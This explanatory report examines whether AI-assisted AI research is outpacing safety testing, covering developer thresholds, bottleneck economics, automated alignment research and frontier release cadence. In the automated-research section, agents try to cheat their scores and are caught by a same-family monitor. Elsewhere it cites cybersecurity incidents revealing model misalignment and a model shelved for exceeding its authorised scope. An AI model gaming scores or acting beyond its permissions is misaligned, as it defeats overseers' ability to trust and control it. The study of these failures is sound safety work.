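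The evidence so far gives some support to the view that early thresholds leave time to act. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while human researchers remained in control, mostly because they used AI as an assistant. A threshold set at double speed can therefore be reached before AI runs the research by itself. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, so the period of human control may be short. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had reached about 1.9x before it declared anything.

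### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

One objection to OpenAI's Critical level is that it would be met only after most of the danger had arrived. Its lagging indicator requires progress to run at 5x the old rate for several months. One critic reads "several months" as six and calculates that this would allow about three years of progress at the old rate before the indicator took effect. Six months at 5x is actually two and a half years of old-rate progress, and if "several" means three months, the figure is only 15 months.

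The indicator's example of a generational improvement is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. This implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that kept up the four-week pace for six months would complete six such steps and begin a seventh. If a ten-week test began when the first of these models appeared, two more would appear before it ended.

The critic also assumes that the pace jumps from 1x to 5x at once, though he grants that this is unrealistic. A gradual rise is worse for OpenAI. Suppose a company's pace climbs steadily from 1x to 5x over a year and then stays there. The next table compares when three kinds of trigger would take effect.

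| Trigger | Months after the rise begins | Pace at that moment | Old-rate progress since the rise began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace reaches 2x, and the company forecasts this correctly | 3 | 2x | 4.5 months |
| Progress over the past year comes to double the old rate | 8.5 | 3.8x | about 20 months |
| Pace has stayed at 5x for six months | 18 | 5x | 66 months |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's lagging indicator takes effect after five and a half years' worth of progress, nearly twice the critic's figure. The middle row shows a risk for Anthropic too. A company that waited to observe a full year of doubled progress would be moving at almost four times the old pace by the time it acted, so the trigger comes early only if the company forecasts well.

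The framework contains an answer to the objection. The lagging indicator is only one of two ways to reach the Critical level. A model also reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, whatever the pace of progress. If that kind of agent causes the 5x speed-up, this leading indicator would be met first, perhaps long before, and the calculations above would matter much less.

A company could get to 5x before AI surpasses its best scientists, depending on how it gets there. By Amdahl's law, it can move five times as fast once the steps that haven't sped up take no more than a fifth of the original time. Favaro and Clark estimate that setting the direction takes far less than a fifth of the work, so excellent AI engineers directed by human scientists might be enough. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish sums up METR's conclusion: AI can't yet make the most important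 contributions to model training on its own. Yet Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled. A developer could then reach high speed while its staff truthfully reported that no model was a superhuman research scientist.

That indicator is also hard to judge. The critic complains that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for deciding when an agent is superhuman, and no measure for telling whether two generational improvements are equivalent. Such a measure seems difficult to write, since Anthropic's attempt produced a figure that depended on an informal estimate. But a vague condition lets the company decide whether it has been met, when the company's next model depends on that decision.

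OpenAI's other answer is the High level, which is meant to be met much earlier. A researcher with one very good assistant does at most two people's work, and doubling the number of people doesn't double progress, so a company should reach High before its pace has doubled. High already triggers security controls during development, according to the framework as quoted by METR, so it is wrong to object that OpenAI does nothing until progress has been running at 5x for months.

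The remaining concern is the gap between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI extends its other safeguards to the development stage only at Critical. This matters more for AI research than for weapons or hacking, because a model speeds up research when the company uses it internally. A developer could reach High and then double or even quadruple its pace of research without reaching another of OpenAI's AI research thresholds, provided none of its models counted as a superhuman scientist. Anthropic's doubled rate falls within that range.

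## The case that bottlenecks, or faster testing, will keep the two in step

Some people expect testing to keep up with AI development. One argument is that AI research depends on things AI can't easily speed up, such as computing power and human judgement, so new models will arrive only a little faster than before. Another is that development will speed up a lot, but the same AI systems will speed up testing and safety research by about as much. If either is right, developers will rarely need the extra time that early thresholds provide.

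### The bottleneck formula

The bottleneck argument rests on Amdahl's law, by which the steps that don't speed up limit the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does the work that used to fill 80 of them 12 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 6.7 and the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 26.7 days, so it goes 3.75 times faster, not 12. In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster,

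$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Better AI makes little difference from there unless it can do more of the work. If AI sped up the 80 days' worth of work by a factor of 100 instead of 12, the project would go 4.8 times faster, and if AI did that work instantly, the project would go 5 times faster. But if AI took on another 10 days' worth and sped it all up by a factor of 12, the project would go 5.7 times faster.

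The formula helps to reconcile two of METR's figures for Anthropic, the roughly 12-fold productivity gain that employees reported and the company's overall speed-up of about 1.9x. Both could be true if AI did about half of the company's research work 12 times faster and the other half took as long as before.

Amdahl's law assumes that the company keeps doing the same mix of work. But when programming becomes almost free, a company can do more of it. It might check each experiment more carefully before running it, and so need fewer experiments. The gain is then larger than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on how well labour can replace computation.

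### Whether labour can replace computation

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 means if computation becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, companies use 1% less of it per hour of labour. A lower elasticity means they find it harder to replace computation with labour.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computation matters a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. Suppose labour is a third of research costs, and AI gives a company 100 times as much labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output rises only 1.5-fold, the same as Amdahl's law gives if AI speeds up a third of the work 100-fold. With an elasticity of 1, output rises 4.6-fold. If labour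 could replace computation perfectly, output would rise 34-fold.

Two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation. The new paper calls their findings inconclusive, partly because it's unclear whether experiments need more computation as models grow. The best evidence would come from a company that gave its teams random amounts of labour and computation and compared their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

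AI companies use a lot of computation on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a product. This fits the view that experiments are the bottleneck, but an AI system that chose experiments better could learn more from the same chips.

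Better algorithms may also be of little use without more computation. A 2025 paper by Gundlach and others found that pretraining efficiency had improved by about 2.5x a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5x a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation. Once *A* is larger than *T*, further improvements to the algorithms add nothing. If a company stopped adding chips, its models would stop improving at *T*², however many AI researchers it had. But the paper also gives another explanation for the finding. Researchers expected more chips every year, so they may have looked for methods that work well at large scale, and with a fixed supply of chips they might have found different ones.

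### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in computation or human labour. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires each improvement in AI to raise research effort enough to make the next improvement at least as large.

Their estimate follows the loop in three steps. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. Judging by the past relationship between computation and the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

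The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't yet clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which averages about 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the feedback was probably weaker than that.

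A return of 15% per point, compounded over those 16 points, would have raised research effort about ninefold. Anthropic's employees later reported a larger gain to METR, but this doesn't show that the company has passed the threshold. They were describing a newer model than Opus 4.8, so the gain built up over more points, and individual productivity is only one part of research effort. However, the 9% is an average over a period that began with almost no gain, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that they didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

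In a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Under their formula, Naam's range would mean that research effort had grown only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold. A good part of the disagreement may therefore be about how much to discount researchers' reports of their own productivity.

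Naam discounts it heavily, citing OpenAI's records of research tasks its staff gave to AI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. An AI working alone would have to complete many such tasks in a row. If each one succeeded or failed independently, it would complete ten without an error only about 22% of the time. Naam also points out that in Anthropic's data, Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

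These records are good evidence that AI can't yet run research alone, but weaker evidence that it can't speed research up, because AI that needs five minutes of a person's help may still save that person hours. Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic, mostly from AI that assists people.

Results on optimising code also suggest that early gains may not last. Claude's 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's recurring test came from code with plenty of room for improvement. METR ran a harder test based on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up over 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a recent record-holding version and up to $10,000 each for computation and other costs. According to The Decoder, the models made only small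 contributions. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of uneven progress to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times more efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times more efficient, and improving it further can never make training more than twice as efficient. During a spurt, a developer might finish several generations of models quickly and then slow down again. Testers would fall behind for a while but could catch up afterwards.

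### Which bottlenecks could give way

The human bottlenecks look the most likely to shrink. Anthropic has already handed part of its code review to Claude. AI could also help supply data, because much of the data now used to train models after pretraining consists of automatically scored practice tasks, which AI systems can help design. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years once it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He adds that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, since it would work about 10 times as fast and never stop.

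The resemblance is weaker for choosing which problems to work on, and for work that must succeed outside the laboratory. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research would run short of evidence from real-world use, which shows whether a higher score means a more useful model. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that progress might accelerate only in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Developers would still have reason to worry, because it is also easy to check whether a break-in to a computer worked, so hacking would probably be among the abilities that improved fastest.

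Physical bottlenecks are harder to remove. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But data centres need land, power and permission. In the United States, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

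### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about the world outside the laboratory. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as transformative in the way electricity was, and divides its spread into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. They expect the last stage to take decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators, and they took 40 years to work out that they should redesign the whole factory.

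If this is right, many effects of a new model reach society long after its release, and governments have more time than the release dates suggest. The argument applies less to dangerous capabilities, because a terrorist who gets help from a model doesn't need the economy to reorganise first. A developer that uses its own model for research can also skip most of these stages.

In his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan himself said that the framework holds unless some future discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". So the framework is a reason to expect slow effects from ordinary progress, but it doesn't settle whether AI research will accelerate.

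### Automating safety research

If development does speed up, AI might still help safety work keep pace. The most detailed evidence comes from an Anthropic research programme. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round refusals.

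Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent read the scores and tried again. The program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, and combined these figures across the benchmarks so that a method with no gain on one of them scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

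Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20% on average, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

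Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is some evidence against the view that human judgement will remain a bottleneck, at least for problems that already have a good score to aim at. However, people chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks.

Another experiment is closer to the situation developers would face. Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. If this carries over to future models, a developer could use each generation to correct the next in days.

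There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The check on general abilities could only catch drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive the heavy reinforcement learning that commercial models go through. In 39 of the 1,601 attempts, an agent tried to cheat, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. A monitor caught these attempts, but the monitor was a Claude model, like the agents, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

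Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability even when AI does the research. They were able to try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. Harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and finding them reliably may take many long runs.

### Automating the tests

Fixing a fault that a benchmark already measures is easier than discovering whether a new model has a dangerous one. For testing to keep up, AI has to help with discovery too. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. A judge model then scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both the provoking model and the judge. Anthropic's alignment researchers have also automated the search for kinds of user request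 that make a model act out of character, so that they can find such failures before release.

Tools like these can run thousands of conversations without waiting for anyone, but they tend to find the kinds of problems their designers thought to look for. When Anthropic examined a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that serious. Running the same audits faster would not have changed that. The company has since added tests for the behaviours in question, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, but it says that finding a model's most worrying behaviours before release is still difficult.

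None of these tools measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the slowest steps in testing are the ones that measure this. An uplift trial needs human volunteers, and AI can speed up the data analysis but not the volunteers' learning.

### How much faster testing would help

Amdahl's law applies to testing as much as to research. The table uses the earlier example of an imaginary developer that produces a new generation every 26 weeks and tests it for ten weeks. It assumes that AI does part of the test 12 times faster. The last column shows how much development would have to speed up for the next generation to arrive just as the test ended.

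| Share of the test that AI speeds up | Length of the test | Speed-up at which testing falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | 2.6x |
| 50% | 5.4 weeks | 4.8x |
| 80% | 2.7 weeks | 9.8x |
| 95% | 1.3 weeks | about 20x |

Speeding up the automatable part of a test is therefore worth doing even if the rest stays slow. At around METR's 2x, the full ten-week test still finishes in time, and halving its length would leave time to investigate surprises. The slow steps matter more at higher speeds. If AI can't speed up five of the ten weeks, the test never takes less than five weeks, and it falls behind once development goes more than 5.2 times faster.

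The outcome depends mostly on whether AI can do as much of the testing as of the research. If it does 80% of each at 12 times the speed, the test shrinks to 2.7 weeks and the gap between generations to 6.9 weeks, so the test takes up the same fraction of the gap as before. If it instead does 95% of the research but only half of the testing, at the same speed, a new generation arrives about every 3.4 weeks and the test still takes 5.4 weeks.

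A developer can see within hours whether a change has made training cheaper or raised a score, but evidence that a model is safe takes longer to gather and is harder to check. A developer that waited for that evidence before putting each model to work would take longer to complete each round of the feedback loop. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies the length of each round as a neglected influence on how explosive growth can be.

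## Whether the time between frontier models has shortened since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic now release models much more often than the imaginary developer in the earlier tables, which finishes a new model generation every 26 weeks. In 2026 the median gap between main releases was about eight weeks at OpenAI, half what it had been a year earlier, and between seven and ten weeks at Anthropic. The trend at Google, Meta and xAI is less clear. These figures depend on what counts as a release.

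### Counting the main releases

A broad count makes frontier releases look more frequent than they are. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper article, lists 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks of that period. It includes small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 mini, and it counts the three versions of GPT-5.6 separately, though they came out on the same day.

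The table below uses a stricter rule. A model counts if it has a new name or version number and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than its developer's earlier main releases. Small or fast versions, "Pro" versions and updates that keep the old name don't count. Dates up to mid-August 2026 come from Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index. Later entries are models that the developer or the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked above the developer's previous best. Each gap belongs to the year in which it ended.

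| Developer | Year | Main releases | Median gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | – |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | 122 |
| | 2025 | o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | 120 |
| | 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 56 |
| Anthropic | 2023 | Claude 2 (11 Jul) | – |
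| | 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | 173 |
| | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 75 |
| | 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 48 |
| Google | 2023 | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) | 210 |
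| | 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May) | 153 |
| | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | 232 |
| | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 4 Argon (October), 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | 93 |
| Meta | 2023 | Llama 2 (18 Jul) | – |
| | 2024 | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | 186 |
| | 2025 | Llama 4 (6 Apr) | 257 |
| | 2026, to August | Muse Spark (8 Apr), 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug) | 92 |
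| xAI | 2024 | Grok-2 (12 Dec) | – |
| | 2025 | Grok 3 (9 Apr), Grok 4 (9 Jul) | 105 |
| | 2026, to August | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), Grok 4.5 (8 Jul), Grok 4.6 (12 Aug) | 141 |

The gap between OpenAI's frontier models stayed at about four months through 2024 and 2025 and then halved. Anthropic's gap shortened in both years. The 2026 figures for Google, Meta and xAI rest on three gaps each, and these vary widely, with Meta's running from 27 days to just over a year.

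Including or excluding a single model can change a median a lot. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 as part of a cheaper line than Fable, but the table includes it because Artificial Analysis ranked it above Fable 5.1 in September. Without it, Anthropic's median gap for 2026 would be 70 days, hardly shorter than the year before. The rule also excludes the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept its name but gained more than four points, a larger gain than most new versions make. Including it would cut Anthropic's 2024 median from 173 days to 124. Google's gap of more than seven months in 2026 exists only because the rule excludes its Flash models, one of which had overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro by August.

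The release dates are also uncertain. Three Epoch AI pages imply three different dates for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 25 March and 9 April 2025, because some record an announcement and others record the day customers could use a particular version. For Gemini 4 Carbon, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 10 November and says that its dates come from the companies' announcements. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, had described Carbon as already released on 2 November, but it also reported that Claude Fable 5.5 was imminent, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 instead. Google's median gap between models is 93 days with either date.

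A ten-week test, the length used in the earlier examples, would have fitted comfortably between OpenAI's releases in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI typically released its next model two weeks before such a test would have ended. Outside testers who examine every company's models have even less time between releases. The five developers together made nine main releases in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 22 from 1 January to 17 November 2026, or about one every 15 days in 2026.

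### How long a model stays ahead

Epoch AI has also measured how long each record-setting model kept the top score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Epoch counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, and they held the top score for a median of about seven weeks.

In the version of the index that Epoch downloaded in September, the lead passed to a different company only nine times out of 17. Often one OpenAI model replaced another. The Decoder reported that the lead changed hands 17 times, which makes the race sound closer than it was. Epoch also counts any increase as a new record, however small. When it published the analysis in July, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Fable 5 by 0.3 points. By September, Epoch had recalculated the scores and Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points.

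The time a model spends in the overall lead hasn't become much shorter since GPT-4 lost it. By Epoch's September dates, the median time before a new model took the lead was 62 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 48 in the first half of 2026. The number of main releases rose much faster than the number of lead changes, so a growing share of releases didn't take the lead.

### Faster progress or smaller steps

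Shorter gaps between releases mean faster progress only if the gain per release doesn't shrink proportionally. The next table shows the gain per release for OpenAI and Anthropic. The September 2026 scores come from Lee's Epoch analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Lee used a later version of the index, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scores about a point higher, so the calculation subtracts a point from both scores.

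| Developer and period | Average gap | Average gain per release | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5.2 (Dec 2024 to Dec 2025) | 120 days | 3.5 points | 11 points |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra (Dec 2025 to Sep 2026) | 53 days | 2.4 points | 16 points |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (Jun 2024 to Nov 2025) | 104 days | 4.0 points | 14 points |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1 (Nov 2025 to Sep 2026) | 56 days | 2.6 points | 17 points |

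The score gain from one model to the next shrank by about a third at both companies, while the time between releases roughly halved. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, but by less than the release dates suggest. This modest speedup is uncertain for OpenAI, because it almost disappears if the calculation uses the company's stronger Pro versions. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025, two points above the ordinary GPT-5.2. OpenAI gained 12.6 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and 13.7 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. Each score also has an error of about two points either way.

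A model can set an overall record without beating the best score in every field. GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch's overall index and scored a new high of 170 on the mathematics version. On the software engineering version it scored 164, three points below Fable 5.1, which had come out two days earlier.

Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It took four measures of capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked how well the curve predicted the later ones, and repeated this as more results came in. Since more frequent releases can look like faster progress, Epoch also ran the test on daily values interpolated between record-setting models and reached the same conclusions.

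On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

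Epoch AI updated the result for its own index in September. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch fitted the newer trend, a straight line, to models released up to June 2026. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out, within a point of Astra's actual score.

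In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the speed-up at about 90% and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Both analyses place the change in rate during 2024, when OpenAI was still releasing a main model every four months. The gaps between releases were shorter in 2026, but the industry's best score has so far stayed on the same trend. On this evidence, most of the recent shortening comes from releasing smaller improvements more often.

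This makes each new model more familiar to testers and keeps old results informative across more releases. But testers still have to examine each model, because safeguards and behaviour can change between two models with similar scores.

### Why published counts disagree

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship models from seven companies and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Extending that trend would give a new frontier model every day by about 2029, but Segreto warns against doing so because much of the fall comes from more companies releasing models. If eight companies each release a model every 60 days, a new one appears every 7.5 days on average, without any company speeding up.

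His average gaps for single companies still fall sharply. Anthropic's went from 116 days in 2024 to 55 and then 29, and OpenAI's from 103 to 52 and then 35. His gaps are shorter than those in the table above because he counts more models. He thinks part of the fall came from a one-time change, when companies began releasing smaller upgrades instead of saving everything for an annual flagship.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that releases were speeding up only at OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek showed no lasting acceleration. SwiftAlerts says its count excludes point releases, but its examples include two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

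Both analyses also report that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and gives it 152.6 points, almost 20 more than Llama 4. With Muse Spark and the two updates that followed included, Meta no longer counts as a company that had stopped releasing frontier models. This doesn't establish that Meta is accelerating, since three releases in four months after a year without any could be a single burst.

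The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, counted about 20 releases a month from major companies, with a flat trend since November 2025. Gains of three points or more on Artificial Analysis's index came about 3.5 months apart. His data start after most of the shortening had happened and include every minor model, so they don't contradict the counts over longer periods. They support Epoch's picture of steady progress at the top, with many smaller releases in between.

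Keenable's automatically generated report *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) averaged the last five gaps between benchmark leaders. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. These figures are weak evidence for a trend in either direction, because nobody appears to have checked them by hand and an average of only five gaps can change sharply when several releases come close together.

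### What could be shortening the gaps

Competition affects when companies release the models they have. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February 2026. In July, xAI, OpenAI and Meta released models within two days of one another. In November the three largest American developers released flagships within ten days, and Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. With 22 main releases in the year, some would fall close together by chance, but companies also gain from responding to a rival quickly.

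Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an improvement. OpenAI named a 0.3-point improvement GPT-5.4 and a 2.2-point improvement GPT-5.5. A release can also mainly lower the price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

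Reinforcement learning is one possible technical explanation for shorter gaps between models. A company can train a pretrained model further on new practice tasks and release the result, without spending months on another pretraining run. Epoch links the acceleration of 2024 to this kind of training. WeirdML fits the explanation because it limits models to five attempts without outside tools, which isn't what recent training has focused on. But companies also began to use more computation on each answer around the same time, and Epoch can't separate the effects.

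More chips let a company train more models at once or finish each one sooner. But a bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher.

SwiftAlerts argues for AI assistance as an explanation for faster releases, because engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI use their companies' own models to help build the next ones. It concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would explain its data equally well.

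OpenAI has since reported direct evidence of such assistance. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That model arrived at the end of the period in the table, so it can't have shortened the earlier gaps. But weaker models may have helped shorten them, and an unreleased model could have met the threshold earlier.

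Release dates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because all of them would shorten the gaps between models. The size of each improvement helps a little. If companies had only divided the same progress into more releases, each improvement would be proportionally smaller and the yearly gain would stay the same. Reinforcement learning, extra chips and AI assistance could all raise the yearly gain. Telling those three apart would require records that companies rarely publish, such as how much computation each model used, when its training finished and how much of the work AI did.

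### What public dates leave out

Companies can release a model long after they finish building it, so release dates don't show exactly when models were finished. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore 75 days. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, there would have been two gaps of about five weeks each, and its development would have looked faster from outside.

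Customers can also receive a model before its official release. More than two weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra launched, 凤凰网 described a user's bill in which about a fifth of the calls had gone to that model. The report is unconfirmed, but companies often test new models on a small share of their traffic.

A company can also finish models faster without changing any date in the table if it keeps them for its own researchers, as with the unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied.

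## Ways to detect that AI is speeding up AI research

Release dates reveal a speed-up late and give little evidence of its cause, so researchers study the research work more directly. They test AI systems on research tasks, ask staff how much AI helps them, run experiments comparing work done with and without AI, and measure how much of the work AI does. These methods differ in how early they could give warning, and most have already had problems.

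### Research tasks for AI

The simplest test is to give a model the kind of work an AI researcher does. A high score is hard to interpret, because the model may still fail at parts of the job that the test leaves out. Developers therefore use the results mainly to rule out a danger, which works only while models score badly.

Anthropic reached that limit in February 2026. Its test suites included training a language model, forecasting time series and building a compiler. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had roughly reached the scores below which the company could simply rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on an employee survey. One internal team wrote up the evidence, a second team criticised it, and the chief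 executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision.

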